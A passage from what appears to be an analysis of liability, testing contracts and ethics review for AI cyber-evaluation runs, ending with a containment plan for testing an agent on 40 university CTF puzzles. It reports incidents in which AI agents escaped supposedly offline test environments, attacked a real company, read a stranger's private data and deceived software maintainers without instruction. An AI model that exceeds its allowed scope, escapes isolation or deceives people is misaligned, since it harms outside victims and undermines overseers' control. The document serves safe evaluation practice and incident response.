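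This defence is weaker for testers who deliberately open the connection, especially after the summer of 2026. Knowing that an agent might stray is still different from knowing that it will, but a tester who watches an agent enter a stranger's system and lets it continue can hardly claim ignorance.

To win a civil claim for negligence, a victim would have to show that someone owed it a duty of care, fell short of a reasonable standard and caused it harm, but would not have to prove intent. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect courts to judge reasonableness partly by the US agencies' ten practices, although the agencies say that these are not legal guidance. An evaluator who ignored the practices might therefore struggle to defend an unmonitored test.

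Victims may find it difficult to prove a harm that courts will compensate. For many, the main loss would be the cost of investigating the intrusion, and courts in both countries are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue for investigation costs, but only if someone violated the Act, which again raises the question of intent.

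Three parties might share the blame. The environment's supplier controls the network, the tester chooses the instructions and supervision, and the developer trains the model and decides whether to switch off its filters. One organisation may do two of these jobs, as AISI did when it tested other companies' models in its own environment.

The US agencies' definition of a "control incident" covers significant uninstructed actions that break an operator's explicit or implicit limits, including cases in which the agent exploits a human configuration mistake. Under this definition, the lack of a written scope would not make Opus 4.7's attack on a real company acceptable. The definition helps evaluators manage and report incidents, but it does not cover who should pay for any damage.

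Contracts can settle that among the three parties. The SC Media commentary notes that penetration testers already agree on targets, exclusions, login details and stop conditions. AI testing contracts also need to cover the test environment, because a careful scope is little help if the network does not work as everyone believes. The commentary recommends keeping a record of the configuration used for each run, so that a supplier who finds a fault months later can tell customers which results it affected.

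Contracts should also specify how quickly each party must report an intrusion and whether one party will cover another's losses. National Law Review recommends checking confidentiality clauses too. If a supplier needs a customer's consent before telling a victim about an intrusion, the victim could be left waiting while lawyers negotiate.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends common technical, procedural and contractual controls for outside testers. Their access should be no wider than necessary and should expire on time. Google supported the project and would benefit from such rules as a developer, but they would also benefit a small testing firm that now has to negotiate different terms with each customer.

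The victim is not a party to any of these contracts and cannot be expected to work out which company misread which instructions. Whoever starts the run should therefore deal with the victim first, pay for reasonable repairs, and recover the money from the other companies afterwards. This is a proposal about fairness, not a statement of current law. The parties could adopt it by contract without waiting for a court ruling.

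The official responses so far have done more to establish facts than liability, and none of them can award compensation to a victim. AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities on the day it discovered its incident, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, and a US senator wrote to Meta asking for information about its case. METR's reviews concern what the agents did and why.

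### Should a research ethics board review the test?

Under the US federal rules that university ethics boards apply, research involves a human subject if researchers obtain information by interacting with a living person or use identifiable private information about one. A test in which a model attacks a fictional bakery's systems inside a sealed container has no human subjects.

An open connection can change that without anyone planning it. AISI's agent lied to software maintainers, whom AISI had not set out to study, and the early version of Opus 4.6 read a stranger's private information. A board that asked only whom the researchers intended to study would probably have let both tests proceed.

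Computer scientists faced this problem in 2020, when researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to maintainers of the Linux kernel to see whether reviewers would catch it. The university's ethics board decided that this was not research on human subjects. But the maintainers felt that the researchers had experimented on them without consent, and in 2021 a leading maintainer banned contributions from the university. Mythos 5 did something similar on its own initiative, and the maintainers it deceived had not consented either.

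Boards could avoid this mistake by asking whom a test might harm, as well as whom it is designed to study. The Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computer research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, takes this broader view. A board cannot consent on a maintainer's behalf, but it can decide that the risk is too high to impose without consent.

Board review has practical problems. Many board members could not tell whether a firewall works, and a full review may take weeks, while Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to test a model. Reviewing every run would also be wasteful when thousands use the same environment. The US agencies allow one risk assessment to cover several runs, which is a useful model here.

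A review board could approve a type of test in advance. Sealed tests with invented data would need only a short check by a security engineer. Any test with a live connection, real personal data or possible contact with outsiders would need a full review by a panel that includes a security engineer. Companies and government institutes would need an equivalent panel, with at least one member who does not benefit from running the test.

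### A plan for 40 challenges

Suppose a university security group teaches with 40 Jeopardy puzzles that it wrote and never published. It wants to know whether it can keep awarding marks for flags or should ask students to explain their solutions in person. The group decides to let an AI agent attempt each puzzle five times and writes this plan.

1. The group will switch to spoken explanations if the agent solves more than half of the puzzles at least once. It counts the best of five attempts because a student with an agent could also try again. This decision gives the test a purpose, but not one important enough to justify exposing outsiders.

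2. The agent will use a publicly available model with its safeguards on. The students would have the same model, so any refusals are part of the answer. A test of the model's maximum skill would need the safeguards off, but the group has no use for that result.

3. The agent's commands will run in a container that can reach the puzzle and nothing else. A separate machine will run the scaffold and connect only to the model developer's service. Each morning, a script in the container will try to contact outside addresses that the university owns. If it gets through, nobody may start a run. The developers whose models escaped from Irregular's environment had also believed that it was offline.

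4. The group will copy security tools, software packages and general documentation into the container beforehand. The agent might do better with a live search engine, so the group will treat the score as a minimum. If the agent solves most puzzles anyway, the group has its answer. If it solves few, the group will add more documentation before anyone proposes a live connection.

5. Every target will contain invented data and use an address ending in .test. The software will generate a new flag for each run, so a flag left over from an earlier attempt is worthless. A solution script must solve each puzzle in the finished environment before the agent tries it.

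6. The prompt will list the permitted addresses and put everything else off limits, including the scoring program. It will tell the agent that it may end the task without penalty if the target stops working or the rules leave no way forward. Any request to go further will receive an automatic no, because an ambiguous answer could sound like permission.

7. Each attempt may last two hours and cost $5, so all 200 attempts will cost at most $1,000. Running eight at once gives 25 batches. At three batches a day, the test will take a little over eight working days. Running overnight would be faster, but nobody would be watching.

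8. The network will block any attempt to reach an outside address, end that run and alert the person on duty. If any traffic gets out, that person must stop all the runs, because they share the same configuration. The group will rehearse this with a harmless script, and will keep the logs on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

9. The group will have contact details ready for the university's security office and the model's developer. If the agent enters somebody else's system, the group's leader will tell the owner on the day the group identifies them, even if nobody yet knows how it happened. The owner may need to change passwords at once. The university will deal with any claim first and argue with its suppliers later.

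10. A security engineer from outside the group will inspect the set-up, and the ethics board's chair will confirm that it needs no full review. Both must look again if the group later wants live internet access, a model without safeguards or targets that contain real people's data.

11. The group will keep the configuration, software versions, approvals and logs for a year. If somebody finds a fault in the environment, it can then identify the affected runs. Two members will also read every run that captured a flag, in case the agent found it without solving the puzzle.

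A developer deciding whether to release a new model could use the same 40 puzzles, but would need to switch off the safeguards, allow much larger budgets and try several scaffolds, because a determined attacker might do all three. Each change gives the agent more opportunity to find a weakness in the container, so the developer would also need stronger isolation and more people on duty than the university group.
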